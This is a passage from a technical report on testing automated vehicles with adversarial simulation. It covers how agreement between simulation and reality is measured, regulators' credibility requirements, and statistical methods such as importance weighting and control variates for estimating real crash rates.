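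A model can learn from videos what an elephant looks like, but not how strongly its skin reflects a laser. A generator is likely to be most accurate where it has many recordings, while an adversary looks for unusual cases. This worsens the selection of simulator errors described earlier. Suppose 900 of 1,000 candidate scenes are common and 100 are rare, and true danger has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The generator's error has a standard deviation of 0.3 in common scenes and 2 in rare ones. The highest-scoring scene is then a rare one about 99 times out of 100. Its expected score is 5.6, but only 1.1 of that is true danger. The adversary usually passes over the highest-scoring common scene, which has an expected true danger of 3.1.

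The way a tester adds a rare object can also introduce errors. Basant and colleagues trained a version of OmniDreams that animates an object pasted into the first image, such as an unusual animal, even if the map has no box for it. The model then has to predict how the animal will move. If the test detects collisions by checking the boxes, it will miss a crash with an animal that has no box.

Learned generators can produce unusual objects, such as elephants, that conventional simulators usually lack. Even a crude elephant may reveal that a car ignores objects it cannot classify. Rejecting every imperfect scene would discard such leads, so testers need to find out which scenes have errors that affect the car's behaviour.

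One way to check a generated scene is to test it against physical laws. In generated fog, a program can estimate visibility from the loss of contrast in the camera image and again from the weakening of the lidar returns. If the two estimates differ widely, the scene is probably impossible. A program can also check that the lidar points on a pedestrian lie where the map puts the pedestrian. Developers can build such rules into training, as Anand and colleagues did for rain and snow. These checks miss scenes that are physically possible but wrong in some other way, such as one in which a dark coat reflects too much light.

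Real recordings of rare events can reveal some of those errors if the generator has never trained on them. For OmniDreams, NVIDIA set aside 5,000 clips that include fog, snow and accident scenes. The main detection scores are averages over 1,000 of these clips, which can hide poor results in fog. A stricter test would generate each rare scene from its map, run the same detector on the real and generated versions, and compare which objects it misses. Testers could also easily stage and record some rare events on a test track, such as a car carrying a mattress on its roof, one of NVIDIA's examples of an unusual object.

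A model that first learned from a huge video collection may have seen an event there even if the event was kept out of its driving data. Rare events also provide few test cases. If the detector gives the same result on the real and generated versions of all 30 events in a test, the true rate of disagreement could still be almost 10 per cent. Where no real recording exists, engineers can use a failure in a generated scene to decide what to try on a track, but a pass is very weak evidence that the car is safe.

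## How agreement between simulation and reality is measured

Some of the comparisons described so far used images, while others used detection scores, driven paths or test results. These measures belong to successive steps of one causal chain. An error in the sensor signal can change what the software detects, which can change how the car moves and therefore the test result. The error can also disappear or grow at any step, so close agreement at one step does not guarantee agreement at the next.

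| Step | Typical measures | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Image similarity, distance between point clouds | A missing pedestrian who covers few pixels |
| Perception | Average precision, share of objects missed | When the misses occur and how long they last |
| Behaviour | Differences in path and speed | A small difference that decides a collision |
| Verdict | Share of tests with the same result, error rates | Why the results differ |

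### Images and point clouds

Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images of the same scene, one small patch at a time. If the patches *x* and *y* have average brightness μₓ and μᵧ, standard deviations σₓ and σᵧ, and covariance σₓᵧ, then

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + *c*₁)(2σₓᵧ + *c*₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + *c*₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + *c*₂)].

The small constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ keep the result stable in dark or uniform patches. Identical patches score 1, and the image's score is the average over all patches.

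Suppose a simulated image matches a real photograph exactly, except that it lacks a pedestrian 30 metres away. The pedestrian would cover only about 110 by 33 pixels, or 0.2 per cent of a 1,920 by 1,080 image, so the similarity score stays above 0.99 even though the car no longer has a reason to brake. Conversely, shifting a detailed image by a few pixels can lower its score sharply without affecting the detector.

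The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images instead of matched pairs. A neural network first turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its content. If these numbers have means **m**ᵣ and **m**ₛ and covariance matrices *C*ᵣ and *C*ₛ in the real and simulated collections, then

FID = ‖**m**ᵣ − **m**ₛ‖² + Tr(*C*ᵣ + *C*ₛ − 2(*C*ᵣ*C*ₛ)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With only one number per image, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. A lower distance is better. The measure ignores which image belongs to which scene. If a generator returned a real photograph of the wrong street for every scene, using each photograph once, the distance would be a perfect 0.

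A common measure for lidar is the Chamfer distance. A program measures the distance from each real point to the nearest simulated point and averages these distances. It then does the same from each simulated point to the nearest real point and adds the two averages. Suppose a sweep has 100,000 points, 40 of them on a pedestrian whom the simulator has left out. Even if each of those 40 points is a metre from the nearest simulated point, the first average rises by only 0.4 millimetres. Testers can make all three measures more useful by applying them only to the area around each road user.

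### Detections

To measure agreement in perception, researchers run the same detector on real and simulated data and compare its scores. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A stricter confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision combines the two by averaging precision over all levels of recall.

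A detector can score the same in simulation and in reality even when the car behaves differently. In the crossing at the start of this report, suppose the detector misses the pedestrian in 16 of the 30 frames recorded during a three-second approach, both in simulation and in reality, so recall is 47 per cent in each. In simulation, misses and detections alternate, so the car brakes almost at once and stops in time. In reality, the detector misses the pedestrian in the first 16 frames, so its first detection comes after 1.6 seconds. The car needed a detection within 1.5 seconds to stop in time, so it enters the crosswalk at about 12 km/h. Comparing the distance at which the detector first finds the pedestrian would have revealed the difference.

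### Paths and speeds

The simplest behaviour measure is the average distance between the simulated and real cars at the same points in time. It is a poor guide to whether a close call ends in a collision. If the simulated car stops 10 centimetres short of a pedestrian and the real car travels 20 centimetres further, their paths are nearly identical but only the real car hits the pedestrian. Large differences can also leave the outcome unchanged, as in the GoMentum case, where the car passed in both simulation and reality with very different clearances.

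Engineers at Volvo Cars compared whole recordings of distance, speed and acceleration. Fei, Andersson and Tingberg (2024), in *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving*, ran the same driving software in the company's simulator and on a test track. The car approached a stationary vehicle, responded to one cutting in, or followed one that changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle ahead. They analysed 14 track runs with two measures. For real values *m*ᵢ and simulated values *g*ᵢ, with averages *m̄* and *ḡ*, these are

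correlation *r* = Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)(*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*) / √[Σ(*m*ᵢ − *m̄*)² Σ(*g*ᵢ − *ḡ*)²],

relative error = √[Σ(*m*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ)² / Σ*m*ᵢ²].

| Quantity | Correlation | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.99 | 2–9% |
| Distance to the other vehicle | 0.79–0.99 | 5–44% |
| Acceleration and braking | 0.81–0.96 | 15–37% |
| Sideways acceleration (lane-change scenario only) | 0.96–0.98 | 22–29% |

*Ranges over individual track runs.*

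The same quantity can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. Sideways acceleration had a correlation of at least 0.96 in every run, but its relative error was never below 21 per cent. A close match on one quantity also did not guarantee a close match on another. In the run with the worst match for distance, the error was 44 per cent for distance but only 9 per cent for speed.

Correlation is a lenient measure of braking accuracy because any two cars that slow to a stop have similar speed curves. Suppose a real car brakes from 42 km/h at 3 metres per second squared and the simulated one at 6. Between the start of braking and the moment the real car stops, their speeds have a correlation of 0.89, which Fei and colleagues would class as high. But the real car needs 23 metres to stop and the simulated one 11, a relative error of 50 per cent, which Fei and colleagues would class as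 poor. Their correlation classes come from a statistics textbook, not from an analysis of how accurate a braking test has to be.

The study tested only how the car responded after detection. The simulator used ideal sensors, and the engineers adjusted the sensors' range and the car's starting speed to match the track runs. This was a reasonable way to isolate the response, but the results provide no evidence about how well the simulator represents detection.

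### Verdicts when failures are rare

Comparing verdicts avoids these problems, but the most obvious summary, the share of tests with the same result, can be badly misleading. Suppose engineers could run 10,000 test cases both in a simulator and with a real car, and got the results below, which are invented.

| | Real car fails | Real car passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car fails | 5 | 25 | 30 |
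| Simulated car passes | 15 | 9,955 | 9,970 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The simulated and real verdicts agree in 99.6 per cent of cases, but the simulator misses 15 of the 20 real failures. A program that always printed "pass" would agree in 99.8 per cent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only 0.20 for this table, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The low kappa indicates a problem but doesn't distinguish missed failures from false alarms.

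Testers therefore need two error rates:

- the missed-failure rate, which is the share of real failures that pass in simulation, here 15 of 20, or 75 per cent;
- the false-alarm rate, which is the share of real passes that fail in simulation, here 25 of 9,980, or 0.25 per cent.

The false-alarm rate and the missed-failure rate are meaningful only together, because a program can avoid all false alarms by always printing "pass" or all missed failures by always printing "fail".

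A stricter test usually catches more real failures but raises more false alarms. Suppose the engineers also count a simulated run as a failure if the car comes within a metre of the pedestrian, and now catch 15 of the 20 real failures but have 400 false alarms. Overall agreement falls to 96 per cent, although the test finds three times as many real failures. The engineers would also have to repeat about 28 simulated failures on a track for each real one they found, compared with 6 before. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria may be appropriate where false confidence is the more serious danger, as long as developers also report the extra false alarms.

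Most of the simulated failures in the table (25 of 30) are false alarms because real failures are so rare, as in the earlier example of a million crossings. An adversarial search changes these proportions by selecting dangerous cases, so researchers should publish all four counts and explain how they chose the cases. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared sets of paired tests that report this information and separate routine cases from those near the boundary between pass and fail.

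Repeating only the simulated failures on a track fills in just the first row of the table. To find missed failures, engineers also have to repeat simulated passes. If 15 of the 9,970 passes were missed failures, engineers would need about 1,800 randomly chosen track tests for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one. Concentrating on narrow passes is more efficient, but the result does not give the missed-failure rate for all cases.

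### What 235 studies measured

A survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, published in October 2026, shows that researchers seldom follow an error along the whole chain. They searched an academic literature database in May 2026 and selected 235 peer-reviewed studies from 4,195 publications. Of the selected studies, 76 per cent worked on reducing the reality gap, some of which also measured it.

| Type of measure | Studies |
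|---|---|
| Sensor signals or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | 37 |
| Safety outcome | 34 |

*A study can appear in more than one row.*

Only 61 studies used measures from at least two of these families, and three used all four. Signals and perception count as one family, so a study that compared only images and detection scores is not among the 61. Using several measures also does not show that an improvement in one, such as the image score, caused an improvement in another, such as the path. To test that, researchers have to change one part of the simulation at a time, as in the small-car experiment where giving the planner the true obstacle positions removed its failures.

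Fifteen of the studies that proposed a way to reduce the gap between simulation and reality did not substantially evaluate whether it worked. Other researchers can seldom do this evaluation themselves, because 80 per cent of all the studies shared no code, data or other public material. If such a paper reports only image similarity, they cannot compute how often the simulated and real verdicts agreed.

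The survey also found few studies of some of the entities that adversaries control. Only 11 addressed the realism of the road or environment, close to the 12 on pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The figure of 11 understates research on weather, because the survey classes some of it, such as a study of how tyre spray affects a lidar, as perception.

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn against treating such counts as a measure of quality or effectiveness. Several papers may describe the same method, and one careful experiment can provide better evidence than ten weak ones. The search excluded industrial reports and anything published before 2018, so carmakers may know more about their simulators than the survey suggests.

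### How practitioners judge fidelity

Song and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners, each from a different company, who judged a simulator's fidelity by its purpose. They considered a simple simulator adequate for testing planning or control, but not for perception, sensor effects or hardware timing. They combined measurements with engineering experience to decide when they had tested enough, and none reported an established method for deciding when scenarios were realistic enough. One warned that critical scenarios produced by optimisation or AI can become unrealistic, which is the main danger of adversarial testing.

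Another practitioner pointed out that a neural network can behave differently once engineers have compressed it to run on a car's computer. If the simulator runs the original network, a test can give the wrong result even when the simulated world is perfect, and comparing images or paths may not explain the discrepancy.

These views come from nine people, seven of whom the researchers found through their own contacts, and nobody checked the views against company records. Still, judging fidelity by purpose fits the earlier distinction between fidelity and validity. But a developer who chooses both the purpose and the acceptable error can adjust them until the simulator passes.

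### What assessors require

Regulators address this risk by requiring manufacturers to justify their choices. In the European Union, the European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles contains a credibility assessment for simulation tools. The manufacturer has to

1. describe the tools, their assumptions and limits, and the purpose of the tests;
2. check the code for errors and search for combinations of inputs that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic;
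3. identify the parameters that affect the results most;
4. compare simulated results with real ones in a set of validation scenarios;
5. estimate the uncertainty of the results and add safety margins where necessary.

The approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out its own physical tests. The outcome determines the range of conditions in which the manufacturer may use simulator results as evidence.

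The second step is especially relevant to adversarial testing, because an adversary exploits the same unrealistic combinations. The defined range also matters, because an adversary often produces scenarios far from those in which the manufacturer compared simulation with reality. The regulation requires only in general terms that the validation scenarios be sufficient for the tools to perform the same way elsewhere.

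For the comparison in the fourth step, the regulation suggests measures such as detection rates, speeds over time and when braking starts. Its examples do not include agreement between verdicts or either error rate, and it sets no numerical threshold for agreement. The manufacturer defines the required level in its own analysis and must justify why the remaining difference is acceptable for the test's purpose. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March, adding requirements for automated valet parking but leaving the credibility assessment unchanged.

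UN Regulation No 157, which covers automated lane keeping, is already in force and requires manufacturers to show that simulation correlates with physical tests, according to Fei and colleagues. The broader global rules mentioned at the start passed a vote on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes the UN rules.

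One version of the new rules, UN Regulation No 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The other version, Global Technical Regulation No 26, is for countries that use a different treaty, including the United States and China. These countries have to adopt it through their own laws.

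The new rules also appear not to specify how closely simulation must match reality. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global regulation relies on a manufacturer's overall safety case instead of explicit performance figures. In October 2026, the responsible UN group was still discussing which provisions on credibility and testing to revise in its next phase, according to documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) reports that participants at a May workshop on wider use of virtual testing in vehicle approval had not yet agreed on how to treat uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

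An assessor's own tests may not be independent of the simulator. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed explanatory text for the draft UN regulation in April 2026 that would let assessors run confirmatory tests virtually, within the scope and capability of the tools. An assessor who reruns a foggy crossing in the manufacturer's simulator repeats any error in the simulator's lidar model.

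ISO 21448, a voluntary international standard, covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as a camera that cannot detect a pedestrian against the sun. Adversarial tests that change the weather or light search for these hazards. Lambertenghi and colleagues write that researchers still need to turn the aims of this standard and of UNECE's guidelines on virtual testing into measurable criteria, including how much disagreement between simulation and reality is acceptable for a given claim.

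The same error can be harmless in one test and change the verdict in another, so a manufacturer can derive a threshold from each test rather than use one for all. In the crossing, suppose the simulated road has just enough grip for the car's braking, but the true friction coefficient could be 0.05 lower. The car might then need another metre to stop. A simulated stop 2 metres before the crosswalk would still be a pass, but a stop half a metre before it would be inconclusive. Lambertenghi and colleagues propose leaving such verdicts unresolved until further measurements or physical tests settle them.

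The margin covers only errors that the manufacturer has thought of and measured, not effects missing from the simulator, such as how fog affects the lidar.

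## Estimating real failure rates from adversarial simulations

As the tests of the self-driving truck illustrated, the share of adversarial runs that fail would not be a crash rate even if the simulated result were right in every case. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, with simulated pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk, at timings chosen to include many risky ones. The system hit them in 79 per cent of tests. The researchers also estimated that it would crash about three times per 1,000 miles in simulated everyday traffic. This second figure relies on importance weighting, which counts each simulated crash according to how often its circumstances arise in reality.

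### Weighting each crash

Let *x* be everything the adversary can vary in one run, *p*(*x*) its probability in real traffic and *q*(*x*) the probability that the adversary picks it. Let *C*(*x*) be 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The real crash rate is the average of *C* over natural driving, the definition used in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024):

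μ = Σ *p*(*x*) *C*(*x*).

Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) does not change the sum:

μ = Σ *q*(*x*) [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] *C*(*x*).

This is now an average over the adversary's runs, with each crash multiplied by the weight *w* = *p*/*q*. After *n* adversarial runs, the estimate is (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) *C*(*x*ᵢ).

For example, suppose pedestrians step out in front of the car in 1 of 10,000 real encounters and in 1 of 5 simulated ones. A crash after a step-out has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. If 100 of 1,000 simulated runs end in a crash, all after a step-out, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/1,000, or 5 crashes in 100,000 encounters. Without the weights, the estimate would be 10 per cent. If crashes happen only after step-outs, the 1,000 runs give as precise an estimate as 2.2 million ordinary encounters would.

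That condition matters because a run without a step-out has a weight of 0.9999/0.8, or 1.25, so a single crash in such a run would make the estimate 26 times as high. About 800 of the runs had no step-out and no crash. At 95 per cent confidence, this is compatible with a crash rate of up to 0.37 per cent in ordinary encounters, about 75 times the estimate. A tester therefore also needs many uneventful runs, or other evidence that the car handles ordinary encounters safely.

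The formula works only if the tester knows *q* and the adversary has some chance of picking every case that could cause a real crash. A search that only returns the worst case it can find has no usable *q*. The likelihood penalty in adaptive stress testing steers the search towards probable failures, but the share of runs that fail is still not an estimate of the real failure rate.

An error in the estimated real frequency changes the calculated crash rate in proportion. If pedestrians actually step out in 3 of 10,000 encounters, the correct weight is 0.0015 and the crash rate is 15 in 100,000. The original calculation's 95 per cent interval of about 4.1 to 5.9 in 100,000 misses this rate because the interval covers only chance variation between runs. Running more simulations would narrow the interval but would not correct the error.

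Weighting also cannot correct errors in how the simulator models sensors. In the example, the simulated car hits the pedestrian after about half of all step-outs. If the real car would hit the pedestrian after nine in ten, perhaps because the simulator leaves out fog's effect on the lidar, the true rate is 9 in 100,000. The weights would not change, because they depend only on how often people step out, and a run in which the simulated car avoids a pedestrian the real car would hit adds zero to the sum whatever its weight.

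### Dense reinforcement learning

Researchers first applied the method to simple traffic situations. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) used recorded human driving to model vehicles cutting in front of an automated one, then made risky cut-ins more common. With weighting, 1,000 simulated miles gave the car as many challenging encounters as 2 to 20 million miles of real driving.

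Failure rates are harder to estimate in traffic with many vehicles, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios *p*/*q* for every decision in it. If an adversary makes 100 two-way choices and raises the probability of one option from 50 to 60 per cent each time, a few runs have most of the total weight. By the usual measure of effective sample size, 10,000 such runs are equivalent to about 170 unweighted ones. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes a solution in which the adversary changes only the critical variables and leaves the rest at their natural frequencies. Unchanged decisions have a ratio of 1, so they do not affect the weight.

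The leading early example is a 2023 study in *Nature* by Shuo Feng and coauthors. They trained virtual drivers with dense reinforcement learning, which removes the uneventful moments from the training data and connects the dangerous ones. These virtual drivers act as adversaries only at the few moments that decide whether a crash happens. If a driver would naturally cut in with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the adversary raises this to 1 in 10, a crash after the cut-in counts as 0.01 of a crash. If the crash takes two such manoeuvres, it counts as 0.0001.

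The tests ran real automated vehicles in virtual traffic on Mcity, an urban test track in Ann Arbor, and on a highway track in Ypsilanti. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method reduced the required test miles by 99.99 per cent, or a factor of 10,000. Feng and coauthors gave a range of 1,000 to 100,000 for this factor. The data for the Mcity simulations came from sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit.

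These speed-ups compare two ways of measuring the crash rate in the same simulated traffic. The researchers call the weighted estimate unbiased, meaning it would on average equal the result of a very long unweighted test in that traffic. How close it comes to the crash rate on real roads depends on how well the virtual drivers match real ones. The physical car provides real braking and steering, but that doesn't correct for virtual drivers who run red lights more often than real drivers do.

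### Where the real frequencies come from

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) continues this research with work on Autoware and explains in more detail how the researchers set the frequencies. They begin with models of everyday driving fitted to recorded traffic. Because such recordings contain very few crashes, the researchers add human error by giving every virtual driver a small probability, at each time step, of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while.

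They then calibrate the error probabilities with crash statistics. In each round, a program multiplies each probability by a factor between 0.5 and 2 to bring the simulated frequencies of crash types closer to the recorded ones. It repeats this because crash rates are only roughly proportional to error rates. After calibration, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data for 2016 to 2021.

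This match is weaker evidence of realistic traffic than Liu and colleagues take it to be, because they had adjusted the error rates to fit crash data. A better test would be to predict crashes in a city whose records were not used in the calibration. Two errors that cancel out can also produce the right total. If virtual drivers make twice as many dangerous mistakes as real ones, but each mistake is half as likely to cause a crash because they are better at avoiding collisions, they will crash with one another at the right rate. An automated car that reacts differently would still face twice as many dangerous situations.

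The adversary multiplies the natural probability of each possible action by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash, then takes control of the vehicle whose actions have the highest total. The crash estimate comes from a model of human driving standing in for the car under test, so the adversary may neglect situations that people handle easily but the software does not. As a safeguard, Liu and colleagues describe averaging the adversary's action probabilities with natural ones. With a mix of 90 per cent adversarial and 10 per cent natural behaviour, no single decision can have a ratio above 10. But the formula they print for this step contains only the adversarial part, multiplied by 3,000, and could give probabilities above 1. Anyone repeating the work would need to resolve that discrepancy, since the weights depend on *q*.

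The researchers ran about 3,500 simulated laps of Mcity and estimated that Autoware would crash 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The laps exposed several faults. The car stopped for a vehicle facing a red light because Autoware's prediction software ignored traffic signals. It also got stuck when a vehicle entering a roundabout encroached slightly, a fault that Autoware's developers later fixed.

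However, this was an easy case for the method. With a crash about every 330 miles, ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. For a car as safe as a human driver, it would need about 33 million miles to produce that many. Importance weighting is most valuable at such low crash rates, and also hardest to check.

The estimate also leaves out perception, because the simulator gave Autoware the true positions of other road users. The tests assumed daylight and sunny or cloudy weather, so they could not include crashes caused by fog, glare or a pedestrian the camera missed. The researchers later drove a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware around Mcity among virtual vehicles, again without using its perception software. The car had several virtual crashes, including one with a vehicle that ran a red light. The researchers found these crashes consistent with the simulation,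 but the drive was meant as a demonstration and they gave no crash rate for it, so it does not confirm the estimate.

### Correcting simulation with paired runs

Real test results can correct a simulated estimate more directly. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, do this with control variates, a standard statistical method for making an estimate more precise with the help of a second, related quantity. They measure *n* scenarios both in reality and in simulation, and run *k* further scenarios only in simulation. If *F* is the real result and *G* the simulated one, the estimate of the average real result is

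mean of *F* over the pairs + β × (mean of *G* over the extra runs − mean of *G* over the pairs).

Suppose a car keeps an average distance of 3.0 metres from other vehicles in 100 real scenarios and 3.4 metres in simulations of the same scenarios. In 10,000 further simulations the average is 3.1 metres, so the 100 scenarios were probably easier than usual. With β = 0.8, the corrected estimate is 3.0 + 0.8 × (3.1 − 3.4), or 2.76 metres. If the simulator always adds 0.4 metres, the estimate is unaffected, because the error cancels out when one simulated average is subtracted from the other.

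The best value of β is *k*/(*k* + *n*) × Cov(*G*, *F*)/Var(*G*). With that value, the variance of the estimate, compared with using the real tests alone, falls to

1 − ρ² *k*/(*k* + *n*),

where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. With ample simulation, this approaches 1 − ρ².

| Correlation ρ | Variance left, one extra simulation per pair | Variance left, ample simulation |
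|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 55% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 36% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 91% |

Luo and colleagues, who work mainly at NVIDIA, tried the method on real drives that a simulator reconstructed from sensor recordings. They used 138 pairs of real and simulated drives at intersections and 75 on bends, with between five and six extra simulations per pair. They estimated the car's average distance from the centre of its lane and its smallest distance from another vehicle. The method reduced the variance of these estimates by 70 to 83 per cent. For the smallest distance at intersections, the 138 pairs were as informative as 807 real drives without simulation.

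The correlations in this experiment were above 0.9, probably in part because each simulation reproduced the street and traffic of the real drive. If a parked van leaves little room, the car will pass close to it both on the road and in simulation. The correlations may be much lower when a simulator has to invent the scene or an adversary's change to it.

In a second experiment, with a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the simulated runs reduced the variance by 0.3 per cent. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a program that predicts the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 pairs would then match 200 real tests. Adding the 50 pairs used for training brings the total to 195, so the saving is small unless developers can reuse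 the program or train it on other data.

### Why rare failures are hard to pair

Each pair has to use the same driving software in matching conditions. The extra simulations also have to come from the same mix of scenarios as the real tests, so developers can't add unweighted adversarial runs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that developers often collect data in unusually interesting or dangerous situations, and that their method estimates averages rather than rare extremes. For example, you cannot tell from an average distance of 2.76 metres how often the distance is zero.

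When crashes themselves are the measure, the tester may be unable to calculate a correlation. If the car crashes in 5 of 100,000 encounters, 138 pairs have a less than 1 per cent chance of including a real crash, and the calculation needs at least one. The correlation may also be low even when the simulator looks accurate. In the previous section's invented set of 10,000 tests, the simulated and real verdicts nearly always matched, but their correlation is only 0.20, so control variates would leave 96 per cent of the variance.

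Measuring a failure rate of 5 in 100,000 to within about 20 per cent takes around 2 million real encounters. Even with a correlation of 0.8, control variates would reduce this only to 720,000, which is still too many. Control variates cut the number of tests by a fixed share, whereas importance weighting can cut it by a factor of thousands.

Testers can combine the two approaches by choosing the paired tests from the adversary's runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a small set of paired runs to correct large simulations of robot arms, and a tester could apply the same method to the crosswalk example. Of the roughly 200 simulated step-outs, 100 ended in a crash and 100 did not. Suppose engineers repeated 20 of each on a track with a dummy, and 12 of the simulated crashes and 2 of the non-crashes ended in a real crash. Scaled up, about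 70 of the 200 step-outs would cause a real crash, and the estimate would fall from 5 to 3.5 in 100,000.

Unlike weighting alone, this corrects for the simulator's errors in both sensing and braking. It is still imprecise, because 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. It also does not correct the assumed frequency of step-outs or reveal crashes in ordinary encounters.

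Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, observe that importance sampling and paired correction work best when the simulator is close to reality. They propose giving more weight to real tests whose outcomes a varied set of simulators can predict with an advantage, as a gambler bets more when the odds are better. They tried the method on walking robots and a robot arm. Because its estimate is a weighted average of real outcomes, it stays at zero until a real test fails, which limits the method's use for rare crashes.

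### Simulated collisions and Californian records

Another check is to compare simulated collisions with records of real ones. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 that companies had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public collection of tests of the Apollo driving software. They compared the five attributes they could extract from both sources: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and collision type.

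| Attribute | Recorded collisions | Simulated collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Wet road | 6.0% | 49.2% |
| Unusual road condition, such as roadworks | 3.2% | 0% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

The large mismatch in rain arises mostly because DeepScenario was designed to use clear and rainy weather equally often. Rain also accounted for almost exactly half of the simulated collisions, so either rain hardly affected the simulated car or the search found about as many collisions regardless of the weather. DeepScenario's first author told the researchers that the simulator had a noticeable reality gap, including in its weather.

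Song and colleagues also converted the attributes of each collision into numbers and measured the distance between collisions. By this measure, every simulated collision was similar to the recorded ones, and 17 of the 24 distinct combinations of attributes in the simulated set also occurred in the records. This is weak evidence of realism, because two rear-end collisions on a dry road in daylight count as identical even if one happened at walking pace and the other at motorway speed.

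The records are also an imperfect standard. Manufacturers write the reports and state whether the car was driving itself. Song and colleagues excluded 254 reports of collisions in manual driving, which may include some where a safety driver took over just before impact. Safety drivers also prevent some collisions, which could help explain why the records contain only one collision with a pedestrian. The recorded cars ran several companies' software on many roads, while the simulated car ran Apollo on four roads.

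Nobody outside the companies knows how many miles their vehicles drove in each condition. It rained on about 19 per cent of days in San Francisco in 2023, but only 5 per cent of the recorded collisions happened in rain. If 1 per cent of the test miles were in rain, collisions were about five times as likely per mile in rain as in other weather. If 10 per cent were, collisions were about half as likely in rain. Importance weights must be based on how often the vehicles drive in rain, not on rain's share of collisions. A tester who reweights simulated collisions until 5 per cent are in rain will therefore match the records without learning whether rain makes collisions more or less likely.

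More recently, *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presented CrashSim, which guides simulated drivers using recorded crashes that resemble the current scene. According to the paper, simulated crashes often leave out the emergency response, the last-moment braking or swerving of a driver who has noticed the danger. Without that response, a simulator can produce crashes that a real driver would have avoided or made less severe. But crash records contain only the cases where the response failed to prevent a crash. To estimate how often it succeeds, researchers also need recordings of near misses and the number of miles driven to collect them.
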